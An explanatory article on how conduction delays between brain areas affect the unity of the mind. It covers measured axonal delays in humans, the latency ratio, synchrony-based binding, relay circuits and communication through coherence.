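# How the brain stays unified despite conduction delays, and what that suggests about very large artificial minds

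## Slow connections and the kinds of unity a mind can have

The unity of the mind is the apparent fact that a person perceives, decides and acts as one subject, although the brain does its work in many places at once. Separate regions of the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet of nerve cells (neurons) on the brain's surface, handle vision, hearing, movement, speech and planning. They exchange information through axons, the long fibres that carry electrical impulses (spikes) from one neuron to others. The time a spike takes to travel along an axon is its conduction delay. Over the longer paths in a human brain this delay is tens of milliseconds, about as long as many of the steps a local group of neurons takes to process a signal, so the information one region receives from another is already slightly out of date.

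Neuroscientists and philosophers of mind have long asked how such a system can produce unified behaviour, and perhaps unified experience. The question also bears on artificial minds, because a machine spread over a building or a planet would have the same problem on a larger scale.

### How fast axons conduct

An axon's conduction speed depends mainly on its width and on whether it has myelin, a fatty sheath that insulates the fibre in segments and lets the spike skip from gap to gap. The slowest signals travel sideways within the cortex. *Synaptic connections formed by patchy projections of pyramidal cells* lists estimates of 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second for these signals in the visual cortex of cats. *L-Type Ca2+ Channels of NG2 Glia Determine Proliferation and NMDA Receptor-Dependent Plasticity* reports speeds of about 0.31 m/s for unmyelinated axons and 0.85 m/s for myelinated ones in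 slices of the mouse corpus callosum, the main bundle of axons joining the two hemispheres.

Large animals also have much faster fibres. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, an electron-microscope study of three human brains and a macaque, cites speeds of up to 27 m/s for cortical axons in monkeys. The widest human fibre in its sample measured 9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The longest human fibres reach about 15 cm, and a spike would need to travel at 30 m/s to cover that distance in 5 ms. The study suggests that a fibre 9 micrometres wide could reach that speed, but this is inferred from its width, as nobody timed a spike in those fibres. Across mammals, delays range from under 0.1 ms in very short axons to over 100 ms in very long unmyelinated ones, according to BioNumbers' *Conduction delays in the mammalian nervous system*, a database entry that draws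 on the physiologists Harvey Swadlow and Stephen Waxman.

Thick axons are scarce because they take up a lot of room. In myelinated axons, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, while cross-section rises with the square of diameter. An axon that conducts at 30 m/s is therefore about six times as wide as one that conducts at 5 m/s, and takes up about as much space as thirty-six of them.

Budd and Kisvárday (2012), in *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, argue that cortical wiring is a compromise between material and delay. A network that joins its points with the least possible wire sends signals on long detours, while direct lines from a centre to every point keep each path short but use far more wire. In their illustrative artificial branching trees, a modest amount of extra wire greatly shortens the paths. They find that the branches of single neurons, and possibly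 the large tracts between regions, are consistent with such a compromise, but they consider the data on local circuits too thin to judge. If they are right, some delay results from having to fit the wiring into a skull. That delay tends to grow with brain size, since *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* reports that callosal axons are no wider in humans than in chimpanzees.

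### Timing signals in living people

Most direct evidence on conduction delays in humans comes from neurosurgery, especially from patients with epilepsy whose surgeons placed electrodes inside the skull to find where seizures begin. Researchers stimulate the cortex at one electrode site and time the response at the others. *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* (Nakae, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure in 14 patients during operations. The researchers sent a 0.3 ms pulse through two neighbouring electrodes once a second and averaged 30 trials to cancel out activity unrelated to the pulse. A response counted only if it exceeded six times the standard deviation of the baseline before the pulse and appeared again in a second session.

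A typical response has an early sharp wave, the N1, within about 100 ms, followed by a slower wave, the N2. Novitskaya, Dümpelmann and Schulze-Bonhage (2023), in *Physiological and pathological neuronal connectivity in the living human brain*, relate the N1 to paths with few synapses (the junctions between neurons) and the N2 to longer chains of relays. Researchers therefore time the N1 to estimate the delay of a direct connection. The N1's peak still comes later than the spikes, because the receiving neurons' reaction takes time to build up.

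Lemaréchal, Jedynak and colleagues (2022), in *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays*, tried to separate the axonal delay from the synaptic one. They had 774,445 responses from 780 patients at 25 epilepsy centres. They fitted a mathematical model of two connected patches of cortex to each early response, with one parameter for the axonal delay and others for the synaptic time constants, which describe how quickly a patch responds to incoming spikes. They kept the 78% of responses that the model reproduced well. In patients older than 15, the N1 peaked at a median of 37.0 ms, but the median axonal delay between areas was 10.2 ms, and only 16% of these delays exceeded 20 ms. The median conduction speed was 3.9 m/s.

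Delays grew with distance. They were under 1 ms within the stimulated patch and at most 5 ms to neighboring patches. Signals from the left pars triangularis, part of a speech region called Broca's area, took 17 ms to reach the lower parietal cortex on the same side and 26 ms to reach the underside of the frontal lobe in the opposite hemisphere. Some connections were faster than their length would suggest. Almost all connections within the hemisphere to or from the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex, took less than 10 ms.

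van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, stimulated the cortex of 74 patients aged 4 to 51 through electrodes on the brain's surface, and divided the length of each tract by the time of the N1 peak. Speeds along the long tracts within a hemisphere rose from roughly 1.5–3 m/s in childhood to 3–6 m/s in adulthood, and responses went on getting faster until at least the age of 30. Because this calculation counts synaptic time as travel time, the axons themselves must conduct faster than these figures. The same crude calculation gave Lemaréchal's group a median of only 1.1 m/s. The likeliest reason for the gap is distance: half of the paths in that data set were shorter than about 43 mm, and a fixed wait at the synapse weighs more heavily on a short journey.

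The two studies differ more sharply on age. Lemaréchal and colleagues found a median delay of 11.0 ms in patients under 15, less than a millisecond longer than in the older group, though over shorter distances. Van Blooijs and colleagues found that responses along the same frontal-parietal tract took one and a half to two times as long in their youngest patients as in adults. If the larger figure is right, a seven-year-old's connections run at about half the adult speed, yet we don't consider a seven-year-old a less unified person. Whatever keeps a brain unified must therefore tolerate that much variation or adjust to it.

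All these numbers come from patients whose doctors chose the electrode sites for clinical reasons. Novitskaya and colleagues warn that such recordings give a "tunnel view" of a few areas per person, and that epilepsy and medication may affect them. The sampling in the large atlas also favours quick connections. It gives delays for 54% of the possible links within a hemisphere but only 8% of those between hemispheres, and it leaves out every response that peaked later than 80 ms, so long, thin, slow axons would hardly show up. The median of 10.2 ms is best read as a figure for the brain's faster signals.

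### The latency ratio

Whether a delay is long or short depends on how long other neural processes take. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so the delays of most connections between areas are many times longer than a spike. The synaptic time constants in the atlas, a rough guide to how long neurons integrate their input, had medians of 5.8 ms for excitation and 7.3 ms for inhibition. Budd and Kisvárday likewise put axonal and integration delays mostly in the same order of magnitude. The gamma rhythm, an oscillation of roughly 30 to 90 cycles a second, completes a cycle in 11 to 33 ms.

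Take a path of 10 cm and a speed of 5 m/s, which is within the adult range for long tracts. The delay is 0.10 m ÷ 5 m/s = 0.020 s, or 20 ms. A gamma rhythm of 40 cycles a second has a cycle of 25 ms, so by the time the spike arrives the sending area has gone through 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 of a cycle. This quotient is the latency ratio, the time a signal needs to cross a system divided by the system's cycle time, where cycle time means the time one local processing step takes:

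latency ratio = distance ÷ (speed × cycle time)

The table shows the same division for single paths. The delays in the first five rows come from Lemaréchal and colleagues. The right-hand column uses a slower rhythm of 10 cycles a second.

| Path | Delay | Ratio, 25 ms cycle | Ratio, 100 ms cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one patch of cortex | under 1 ms | under 0.04 | under 0.01 |
| To a neighbouring patch | up to 5 ms | up to 0.2 | up to 0.05 |
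| Median link between areas | 10.2 ms | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Left frontal to left parietal | 17 ms | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Left frontal to right frontal | 26 ms | 1.04 | 0.26 |
| 15 cm at 5 m/s | 30 ms | 1.2 | 0.3 |

When the ratio is far below 1, every part can receive signals from every other part many times within a single step, and the system behaves almost as if it were all in one place. When it is far above 1, a part finishes many steps before the result of its first step reaches the other side. For gamma rhythms, the human brain's ratio is near 1. The same ratio applies to computers, whose chips have cycle times millions of times shorter than a gamma cycle. The delay depends on signal speed as well as distance. At 0.2 m/s, a typical estimate for signals travelling sideways through the cat's cortex, a signal takes the same 20 ms to cover 4 mm.

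How serious the delay is then depends on which local process counts as the step. Li, Li and Wang (2025), in *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation*, used recordings from the cortex of an anaesthetised marmoset, a small monkey, to measure how long activity persists in each of 33 areas. Sensory areas had short timescales, and association areas, which combine information from several sources, had long ones. In the network model they built from these data, timescales ranged from 50 to 250 ms. A delay of 20 ms is only 0.08 of a 250 ms step, which hardly looks like a problem. So the puzzle is hard if unity depends on events as brief as a gamma cycle, but much milder if it depends on the slow build-up of activity in association areas.

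### The brain as a distributed system

In computer science, a distributed system consists of parts that hold separate state, share no instantaneous clock and coordinate only by delayed messages. The brain fits this description. Each area has its own activity and synaptic strengths, and changes there affect other areas only after spikes arrive. If one area supplied a rhythm as a clock, it would reach the others with the same delays as any other signal.

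Lagarde and Bouisset (2019), in *When is now in a distributed system?*, imagine three areas in a ring, each of which receives the others' past states. From the position of any one area, the other two lie in the past, and since the three positions are interchangeable, nothing inside the ring determines which area is in the present. They conjecture that the brain can fix a "now" only through contact with the outside world, chiefly through movement. They describe this as a thought experiment, not a proof. The argument also depends on the assumption that the brain needs a single present, but it might be enough for information to arrive in time for whatever a person does next.

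### What it means for a mind to be one

Part of the difficulty is that "unity" covers several things, which delays need not affect in the same way.

Functional unity means that information reaching any part of the system can guide any response. Someone who glimpses a key can name it, pick it out by touch with either hand, or draw it a minute later. An experimenter can test this by presenting information through one channel and asking for a response through another, for every pairing of input and response channels. The test needs a time limit, because delay sets a minimum on how soon information can be used. Functional unity therefore comes in degrees, and two areas 20 ms apart may be fully unified for a choice that takes half a second but not unified at all for one that takes 10 ms.

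Phenomenal unity means that a subject's experiences at a given time are parts of one experience. A woman who hears rain while she tastes coffee seems to have a single experience that includes both. If she hears the rain and her neighbour tastes the coffee, no experience includes both. Researchers cannot observe phenomenal unity from outside, so they infer it, mostly from what people report. Reporting, however, depends on functional unity. A patient who cannot report two things together has lost a functional link, but determining whether the patient's experience has also divided requires a theory of how experience relates to function.

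A system has unity of action or purpose when its parts pursue compatible goals and do not undo each other's work. Observers can test for it by looking for plans that hold steady over time, or for conflict, such as one hand unbuttoning a shirt while the other buttons it. This kind of unity survives very long delays. A ship's crew and its owners on shore can keep a common purpose by letter, though hardly anyone thinks they share an experience. Conversely, a person torn between two desires has divided purposes within what seems to be one stream of consciousness.

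Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain unifies activity in distant areas. Some propose mechanisms based on timing: distant groups of neurons that fire in step, rhythms whose alignment opens or closes the route between two areas, or waves that travel across the cortex and use the delays. Others emphasise the layout of the network, either a global workspace that selects one content at a time and makes it available across the brain, or a few heavily connected hubs, with the thalamus and the claustrum, two structures beneath the cortex, as favoured candidates. A third view is that the brain assembles its timeline after the event, so its parts never had to agree at the time. The accounts differ on whether unity requires distant areas to coincide within milliseconds or only to reach agreement before a response is due, and on whether it requires a central place. They also differ in the kind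 of unity they are meant to explain and in how high a latency ratio their mechanisms could tolerate.

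## The view that synchronised firing holds the brain together

The best-known timing account holds that neurons in different places work as one unit when they fire at the same moments. It began as an answer to the binding problem, the question of how the brain keeps track of which perceived features belong to the same object. Researchers have identified more than 30 visual areas in the monkey cortex, and the neurons in each respond to only some features of a scene, such as colour, form or direction of motion. A red car driving left past a blue bus driving right therefore activates neurons for red, blue, car, bus, left and right, scattered over many areas. If each neuron signalled only how strongly its own feature was present, through its firing rate (spikes per second), swapping the colours of the car and the bus would leave much the same neurons active.

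*Time, Assemblies, and Consciousness* (Engel, 1998) reviews a proposal that Christoph von der Malsburg made in 1981 and that Wolf Singer, Charles Gray and their colleagues later tested in animals. On this view, neurons that respond to the same object fire within a few milliseconds of one another, while neurons that respond to different objects do not. A neuron's firing rate still shows how strongly its feature is present, and the timing of its spikes shows which object the feature belongs to. Other neurons can detect this timing because inputs that arrive together add up. *Precise timing of neuronal discharges within and across cortical areas* (Singer, Kreiter and colleagues, 1996) explains that coincident inputs bring a receiving neuron to its firing threshold with very little delay. In principle, the first few spikes of a response could be enough to bind an object's features together.

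Explaining how the brain unifies a mind takes more than explaining how it binds the features of one object. In 1990, Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that synchronous oscillations carry information into working memory and so into awareness. Engel thinks synchrony may be necessary for awareness but that the data do not show it to be sufficient. The theory keeps two objects apart by giving them different timing, yet a person sees the car and the bus in one experience. Something other than synchrony within each object must therefore join them.

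### What the recordings found

The basic experiment uses two electrodes, each next to neurons that respond to a different spot in the visual field. Researchers count how often each time gap occurs between spikes at the two electrodes, and a peak at zero means that the two sites tend to fire together. The sites fire in step when one object moves across both spots, but the synchrony weakens or disappears when two objects cross them in opposite directions. Gray, Singer and others found this pattern in the visual cortex of cats from 1989 onwards, and Andreas Kreiter and Singer found it in a motion-sensitive area of the monkey cortex. In the monkeys, firing rates did not change significantly between the two conditions, so only the timing distinguished one moving contour from two.

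A second kind of evidence came from squinting cats. Cats whose eyes point in different directions from an early age see through one eye at a time when the two eyes receive different pictures. Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues, in *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception*, recorded from such cats while they were awake. When both eyes received a stimulus, neurons that responded to the picture the cat still perceived became more synchronous. Singer and colleagues add that neurons driven by the suppressed eye became less synchronous, while firing rates did not vary systematically with which eye was dominant. Engel describes a similar result in cats with one weak eye, where neurons driven by that eye fired as fast as those driven by the good eye but were much less synchronous. These findings show that synchrony correlates with perception, but not that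 the brain uses the timing.

Conduction delay matters most when the neurons are far apart. Engel, König and colleagues (1991), in *Interhemispheric synchronization of oscillatory neuronal responses in cat visual cortex*, found synchrony between neurons in the left and right hemispheres of cats. Each hemisphere's visual cortex handles the opposite half of the visual field, so the brain would need such a link to bind an object that straddles the middle. The synchrony disappeared when the researchers cut the corpus callosum, so the connections between the hemispheres must have produced it, despite the time that spikes take to cross.

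Later recordings in cats show that the coupling is often looser than the theory requires. *Structural basis of cortical synchronization. I. Three types of interhemispheric coupling* covers 86 pairs of single neurons and 99 pairs of small clusters in paralysed, anaesthetised cats, with one member of each pair in each hemisphere. The peaks in the counts came in three widths: 4 to 28 ms, 30 to 100 ms and 100 to 1,000 ms. Only the narrowest type fits the idea of neurons firing within a few milliseconds of each other, and even a 28 ms peak spans a whole cycle of a 40 Hz gamma rhythm. Oscillatory coupling was rare. The companion paper by Munk, Nowak and colleagues, *Structural basis of cortical synchronization. II. Effects of cortical lesions*, reports that cutting the rear half of the callosum removed the narrow and medium couplings. This confirms that the callosum produces precise coupling, but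 it does not show that the coupling is rhythmic, and much of the theory about delays assumes that it is both.

Anaesthesia may account for some of this looseness, because Singer and colleagues report that synchrony is stronger in awake animals that attend to a stimulus. In *Visuomotor integration is associated with zero time-lag synchronization among cortical areas*, Roelfsema, Engel and colleagues (1997) trained cats to respond with a paw to a sudden change in a visual pattern, and recorded from visual, parietal and motor cortex. While the cats watched and responded, visual and parietal areas fired together without a time lag, and so did parietal and motor areas. Synchrony was strongest between areas with related functions. Singer and colleagues, who describe the same line of experiments, put the rhythm in the high beta and low gamma range, around 20 to 40 cycles a second. Once the reward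 arrived, the areas showed large, unsystematic lags. The wiring between areas does not change that quickly, so the synchrony depended on what the cat was doing.

In zero-lag synchrony, distant groups of neurons fire in step with no consistent time difference. This is surprising because signals between the groups arrive only after a delay.

### Why delay works against firing in step

A simple model shows the difficulty. Treat each group of neurons as an oscillator, which runs through its cycle at a steady speed and fires once per cycle. Its phase is how far it has got through the cycle. Two identical groups excite each other, and each adjusts its speed according to the other's phase, as that phase was one conduction delay earlier:

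speed of group 1 = ω + K × sin(phase of group 2, one delay ago − phase of group 1 now)

The equation for group 2 is the same with the labels exchanged. Here ω is the speed of each group on its own and K, which is positive for excitatory connections, is the strength of the link. Suppose that the two groups are in step and that group 1 then gets slightly ahead. If the link is weak, the gap between them changes at this rate:

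rate of change of the gap ≈ −2K × cos(phase accumulated during the delay) × gap

The accumulated phase is 360° times the latency ratio. If its cosine is positive, the gap between the groups shrinks and they return to firing in step. If the cosine is negative, the gap grows until the groups fire alternately, half a cycle apart.

Lemaréchal and colleagues measured a median delay of close to 10 ms between areas of the human cortex. At 40 Hz a cycle lasts 25 ms, so a 10 ms delay is 10/25 of a cycle, or 144°. The cosine of that angle is negative (−0.81), so the groups cannot stay in step. At 20 Hz a cycle lasts 50 ms, so the same delay is 72°. The cosine is then positive (0.31), and the groups can stay in step.

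The reason is the timing of the spikes. In this model, an input in the first half of a group's cycle delays its next firing, and the delay is greatest a quarter of the way through the cycle. At 40 Hz, each group's spikes reach the other after that point. If group 1 fires slightly early, its spikes arrive earlier in group 2's cycle, closer to the point of greatest delay, so group 2 falls further behind. At 20 Hz, the spikes arrive before that point, so an earlier arrival delays group 2 less and it catches up.

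| Delay | Phase at 20 Hz | In step? | Phase at 40 Hz | In step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 36° | yes | 72° | yes |
| 10 ms | 72° | yes | 144° | no |
| 17 ms (left frontal to left parietal) | 122° | no | 245° | no |
| 26 ms (left frontal to right frontal) | 187° | no | 374° | yes |

The last row shows that a longer delay is not always worse. At 40 Hz, a delay of 26 ms is almost one full cycle, so the spikes arrive as the partner group is firing again. But if the rhythm speeds up to 50 Hz, the phase becomes 468°, equivalent to 108°, and the groups are no longer in phase. Similarly, a path that takes 20 ms in a child and 10 ms in an adult would support synchrony at 40 Hz only in the child. Direct links can produce zero lag for some pairs at some frequencies, but they are a poor basis for a general mechanism.

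Real neurons do not follow a sine function exactly. Esfahani and Valizadeh (2014), in *Zero-Lag Synchronization Despite Inhomogeneities in a Relay System*, analysed pairs of neurons that exchange brief pulses, with equal delays in both directions. For the standard types of neuron they considered, the delay determines whether firing in step or firing alternately is stable. At a few delays between these ranges, neither state is favoured and the lag depends on the neurons' starting states. When the delays in the two directions differ, the pair does not synchronise at zero lag.

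### A third population as a relay

The most thoroughly studied solution uses a third group of neurons. In this arrangement, groups A and C have no direct connection, but each exchanges signals with a group B between them. With a 40 Hz rhythm and a 10 ms conduction delay, A and C each end up firing alternately with B. Both fire half a cycle after B and therefore at the same time as each other, so the delay that keeps them out of step with B helps to synchronise them.

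Vicente, Gollo and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamical relaying can yield zero time lag neuronal synchrony*, simulated this arrangement. They took three model neurons that each fired every 14.7 ms on their own, started them at random phases, and set all the delays to 8 ms. After the neurons had exchanged a few spikes, the outer two fired together to within a millisecond. The researchers then tried thirty delays, from 1 to 30 ms. With the relay, the outer neurons reached zero lag at 28 of them, whereas two directly connected neurons failed over large parts of the range. The exceptions were delays of about 3 and 10 ms, where the firing became chaotic. These are close to a quarter and three quarters of the neurons' cycle, where the cosine rule favours neither firing in step nor alternating. But the rule would also predict trouble near 18 and 26 ms, and the simulation showed none there.

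The relay need not resemble the outer neurons. In further simulations, the effect persisted when the relay fired at a different rate, when it fired only in response to the others, and when the connections were inhibitory instead of excitatory. The researchers then built three networks of 4,175 neurons each, with random connections inside each network and independent background noise for every neuron. Each neuron received input from only 0.25% of the excitatory neurons in a neighbouring network. With delays of 12 ms, the outer two networks fired in step, with a cycle of about 32 ms. When they removed the middle network and connected the outer ones directly, zero-lag synchrony disappeared.

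The relay must have the same delay to both groups for the outer groups to fire together. With delays of 8 ms on one side and 11 ms on the other, the outer neurons fired about 3 ms apart when every spike on a side took the same time. When the delays on each side varied from fibre to fibre, as they do in real tracts, the lag was smaller than the difference between the two average delays.

Whether the relay synchronises the outer neurons can also depend on their starting phases. Viriyopase, Bojak and colleagues (2012), in *When Long-Range Zero-Lag Synchronization is Feasible in Cortical Networks*, ran the relay with a simpler model neuron, in which excitatory input always brings the next spike forward. With a delay of a quarter of a cycle and a fairly weak link, about 90% of the possible starting phases led to a stable state in which the outer neurons did not fire together. The type of neuron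 that Vicente's group used, in which an early input delays the next spike, synchronised much more easily. How robust the relay is in the brain therefore depends partly on which model neuron is closer to real cortical cells.

Some evidence for a relay comes from living animals. Gollo, Mirasso and colleagues (2011), in *Theta Band Zero-Lag Long-Range Cortical Synchronization via Hippocampal Dynamical Relaying*, recorded electrical activity in four mice from the frontal cortex, the visual cortex and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation. While the mice explored, theta, a slow rhythm of about 7 cycles a second, mostly had zero lag between the two cortical areas, and the hippocampus trailed both by 15 to 30 ms. A relay would produce this pattern, and the team's model reproduced it when signals ran both ways between cortex and hippocampus. Zero lag was about 45% more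 likely during exploration than when the mice kept still. The researchers did not switch off the hippocampus to see whether the cortical synchrony would stop, so the case for a relay rests on the similarity between the recordings and the model.

### Common input, learning and matched speeds

In *Mechanisms of Zero-Lag Synchronization in Cortical Motifs*, Gollo, Mirasso and colleagues (2014) tested the widespread assumption that a relay needs no return signals to synchronise two groups at equal distances from it. They gave each model neuron its own random background input and set all the delays to 6 ms. When the driving neuron only sent signals, its spikes triggered simultaneous spikes in the other two only occasionally. Adding one connection back to the driver from either driven neuron made all three reliably coordinated. The driver and that neuron then exchange signals, which at suitable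 delays makes the driver's firing more regular, so the other neuron can follow it. Strong enough common input works without the return connection if the delays match, but weak connections are probably more realistic for the cortex.

Learning can also synchronise groups of neurons. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection gets stronger when its signal arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker when it arrives shortly after. Viriyopase and colleagues found that this rule lets the relay work over a much wider range of starting strengths. In one case, the relay's spikes reached the outer neurons well before those neurons fired, so the rule strengthened the connections until each arriving spike triggered firing immediately. That state is stable, but it makes the circuit's cycle twice as long as the delay. A delay of 10 ms would make the circuit run at 50 Hz, whatever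 rhythm its parts had on their own.

The same learning rule can even produce near-zero lag when signals flow in only one direction. In *Self-Organized Near-Zero-Lag Synchronization Induced by Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity in Cortical Populations*, Matias, Carelli and colleagues (2015) linked a sending population of model neurons to a receiving one that contained its own inhibitory cells. Within one range of inhibition, the connections adjusted themselves until the two populations fired almost together, whatever the connections' initial strengths. Outside that range, the receiver fired after the sender or before it. The result may not apply to gamma rhythms, because the simulated cycle lasted about 130 ms, much longer than a gamma cycle, and the learning rule pushed a three-neuron version away from zero lag.

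The last proposal is that the brain adjusts conduction speed to distance. Vicente and colleagues cite Salami and colleagues (2003), who found that signals from the thalamus take a constant time to reach the cortex however far they travel, because the fibres have different amounts of myelin along the way. To reach targets 5 cm and 10 cm away in 10 ms, the fibres must conduct at 5 and 10 m/s. This makes the delays equal but does not remove them. It therefore helps a relay or common input, both of which need equal delays, but it cannot by itself make two directly connected groups fire at the same time.

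Vicente's group favours the thalamus as a relay partly for this reason, but each half of the thalamus connects almost only to the cortex on its own side. The thalamus therefore could not easily explain synchrony between the hemispheres, which depends on cortical connections, as cutting the corpus callosum has shown.

### Objections and the firing-rate alternative

One objection is that some zero-lag synchrony may be an artefact. Electric fields spread through brain tissue almost instantly, so two distant electrodes can pick up the same source and make the two areas appear synchronised. This mainly affects field potentials, which sum the activity of many cells around an electrode. Singer and colleagues answer that they found similar correlations between the spikes of single neurons in one area and the field potentials in another. This is stronger evidence because a single neuron's spikes do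 not register in a distant area, but the field at the second electrode might still contain activity that spread from the neuron's own area.

Experiments that cut connections give a stronger reply to the objection that synchrony is only electrical spread. Spread does not depend on axons, so any synchrony it caused would survive the cut. When Engel and colleagues cut connections in cats, the synchrony disappeared. *Modeling zero-lag synchronization of dorsal horn neurons* describes a similar test in the spinal cord of cats, where potentials stayed the same size after a cut but were no longer in step. Spread therefore cannot explain all zero-lag synchrony, though it may explain some, particularly in recordings without such a control.

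A more serious problem for the theory is that distant areas often do not fire at zero lag. Viriyopase and colleagues point to recordings of both single neurons and field potentials in which areas synchronise with a consistent time difference. Conduction delays would be expected to produce such a lag, and it may still be useful, for instance if rhythms route signals between areas, as one theory proposes. But it weakens the claim that binding consists of firing at the same moment.

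Zero lag at the source also does not guarantee that spikes arrive together. Suppose that two areas fire in step and send spikes at 5 m/s to a third area, 4 cm from one and 12 cm from the other. The spikes arrive after 8 and 24 ms, which is too far apart for a neuron that detects coincidences within a few milliseconds. Conduction speeds would have to be matched to distance for every area that receives the signal, not only for the path from the thalamus.

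In 1999 Michael Shadlen and J. Anthony Movshon made a more basic criticism, arguing that synchrony could at most label the result of binding. Before the right neurons can fire together, something has to work out which features belong together, and the theory did not explain how. They also doubted that a cortical neuron, with its thousands of inputs, could pick out meaningful coincidences from the many that occur by chance. Supporters can reply to the first point that the connections between neurons do some of the grouping, since synchrony depends on cues such as continuity and common motion. On the second point, Singer's group reported only that its data from slices of visual cortex were compatible with neurons acting as selective filters for timing, especially when the surrounding network oscillates. Engel conceded that definitive evidence for binding by synchrony was lacking.

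Pieter Roelfsema, the first author of the 1997 study of awake cats, argued in 2023 that raised firing rates can bind features without synchrony. On this view, neurons that represent the features of one object all fire faster, and the increase spreads among them through their connections. In the earlier example, the neurons for red, car and left would fire faster than those for blue, bus and right. The obvious weakness is that a raised rate can mark only one object at a time. If the bus's neurons also sped up, nothing would separate its features from the car's. The brain would have to bind objects one after another, leaving features outside the selected object loosely organised. Supporters of synchrony see this as a reason to prefer timing, which could in principle mark several objects at once. But it is unclear whether people fully bind several objects at once, and if they do not, the limit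 is no objection to Roelfsema's view.

Delays are clearly less of a problem for the firing-rate account, because an increase in firing can last for hundreds of milliseconds, so a signal that arrives 10 or 20 ms late still overlaps with it. Passing the increase along five links of 10 ms each would take 50 ms, plus the time each group needs to respond. Binding would therefore be gradual, but it would not require equal path lengths, a particular frequency or a relay in the right place. The main evidence against the account comes from recordings in which synchrony changed but firing rates did not, especially those from monkeys that saw either one moving contour or two. The monkeys could not have used rates in that area to tell which they were seeing. However, nobody has shown that neurons elsewhere in the brain used the difference in timing, and the relevant change in rate may have occurred in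 an area that the electrodes did not reach.

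## The view that rhythms route signals between brain areas

The time lags between distant areas are a problem for binding by synchrony, but they are what one would expect if the brain used rhythms to route signals. Pascal Fries, who led the study of the squinting cats, proposed this kind of routing in 2005 and named it communication through coherence. Coherence means a stable phase relation between two rhythms, whether or not the lag is zero. Fries wanted to explain how the brain selects information. When a person shifts attention from one object to another, different information gets through within a fraction of a second, although the connections between areas stay the same.

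Fries set out the mechanism at length in *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015). In a group of neurons with a gamma rhythm, each cycle has a short period of excitation and a longer period of inhibition. Spikes that arrive during excitation can make the group fire, while those that arrive during inhibition have little effect. A sender can therefore influence a receiver if its spikes are rhythmic and arrive during the receiver's excitation. Fries argues that when attention selects a stimulus, the neurons that represent it develop a stronger and faster gamma rhythm. This entrains the receiver's rhythm, bringing it into line with theirs, so that competing signals arrive when the receiver is inhibited.

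A small calculation shows how much timing could achieve. Suppose that the sender's firing rate rises and falls around an average of 1 by a fraction *a*, and that the receiver's sensitivity does the same by a fraction *m*. Averaged over a cycle, the strength of the signal that gets through is

transmitted signal = 1 + (a × m ÷ 2) × cos(timing error)

where the timing error is the phase by which the spikes miss the receiver's most sensitive moment. With the deepest possible rhythms (a = m = 1), a perfectly timed signal is three times as strong as the worst-timed one, 1.5 against 0.5. With a and m at 0.3, the advantage is only about 9%. Routing by phase thus needs deep rhythms, or neurons whose firing threshold magnifies small differences in input.

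### How a delay changes the phase

For spikes to arrive at the peak of the receiver's rhythm, that rhythm must lag the sender's by the phase accumulated during the delay (360° × frequency × delay). At 60 Hz a cycle lasts 16.7 ms, so a delay of 5 ms is 0.3 of a cycle and the lag must be 108°. If the sender entrains the receiver, the arriving spikes set the receiver's timing, so this lag can arise without a separate mechanism to measure the delay.

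A phase lag that suits signals from area A to area B may not suit signals going back. Suppose B trails A by 108°, which matches the delay from A to B. Spikes that B sends at its own peak take another 108° to reach A, so they arrive 216° after A's peak, when A is inhibited. One shared rhythm can serve both directions only if twice the delay equals a whole number of cycles. The table applies this rule to a 5 ms delay and to three of the delays in the atlas by Lemaréchal and colleagues.

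| Delay | Lag needed at 60 Hz | Gamma frequencies that serve both directions | Change in the lag if the rhythm speeds up by 5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 108° | none | 9° |
| 10 ms | 216° | 50 Hz | 18° |
| 17 ms | 367°, equivalent to 7° | 59 and 88 Hz | 31° |
| 26 ms | 562°, equivalent to 202° | 38, 58 and 77 Hz | 47° |

In the 2005 version, Fries assumed that two-way communication relies on zero-lag synchrony. A relay circuit can produce zero lag, but spikes still take time to travel between the two areas, so they arrive at the right moment only if the delay is close to zero or to a whole cycle. Later recordings also showed that gamma synchrony between areas has a lag. *Communication through coherence with inter-areal delays* (2015), by Fries and colleagues, therefore replaced the two-way link with two one-way links, each with its own delay and lag. The paper cites evidence that signals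 in the two directions use different anatomical pathways and different frequencies.

In this version, gamma mostly carries signals forward, from areas that receive input from the eyes to areas that process it further, while rhythms of about 8 to 20 Hz mostly carry signals back. The delay matters less for the slower rhythms, since a 10 ms delay at 15 Hz needs a lag of only 54°. *Communication between Brain Areas Based on Nested Oscillations* (Bonnefond, Kastner and Jensen, 2017) suggests that synchrony below 25 Hz sets up the link between two regions and acts as a time frame for the gamma activity within it.

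Evidence for the two channels comes largely from Granger causality, a statistical measure of how much one signal's past improves the prediction of another. In macaques, *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* reports stronger gamma influences in the forward direction and stronger beta influences in the backward direction. *Alpha-Beta and Gamma Rhythms Subserve Feedback and Feedforward Influences* (Michalareas, Vezoli and colleagues, 2016) found separate channels in human visual cortex. Phase lag is a poor guide to the direction of information flow. In simulations from *Transmission delays and frequency* (Pariz, Fischer and colleagues, 2021), the population that led in phase was not always the source of the information, and changing the frequency could alter both the amount and the direction of the flow.

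### Recordings from animals that attend

In 2007 Thilo Womelsdorf, Fries and colleagues reported that groups of neurons influenced one another more strongly when their rhythms had certain phase relations. The main evidence on selection came in 2012 from two visual areas in monkeys, V1 and V4. V1 is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. V4 is a later area whose neurons each respond to a larger part of the scene, so one V4 neuron often receives signals about several objects at once.

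In *Attentional Stimulus Selection through Selective Synchronization between Monkey Visual Areas* (2012), Bosman, Schoffelen and colleagues placed two stimuli so that each activated its own site in V1 and both activated the same site in V4. The V4 site synchronised in the gamma range mainly with the V1 site whose stimulus mattered for the task. Both stimuli drove the V4 site equally strongly, so a difference in drive cannot easily explain the result. Gamma influences ran mostly from V1 to V4. In the same year, Kreiter's group in Bremen described the same pattern in two macaques.

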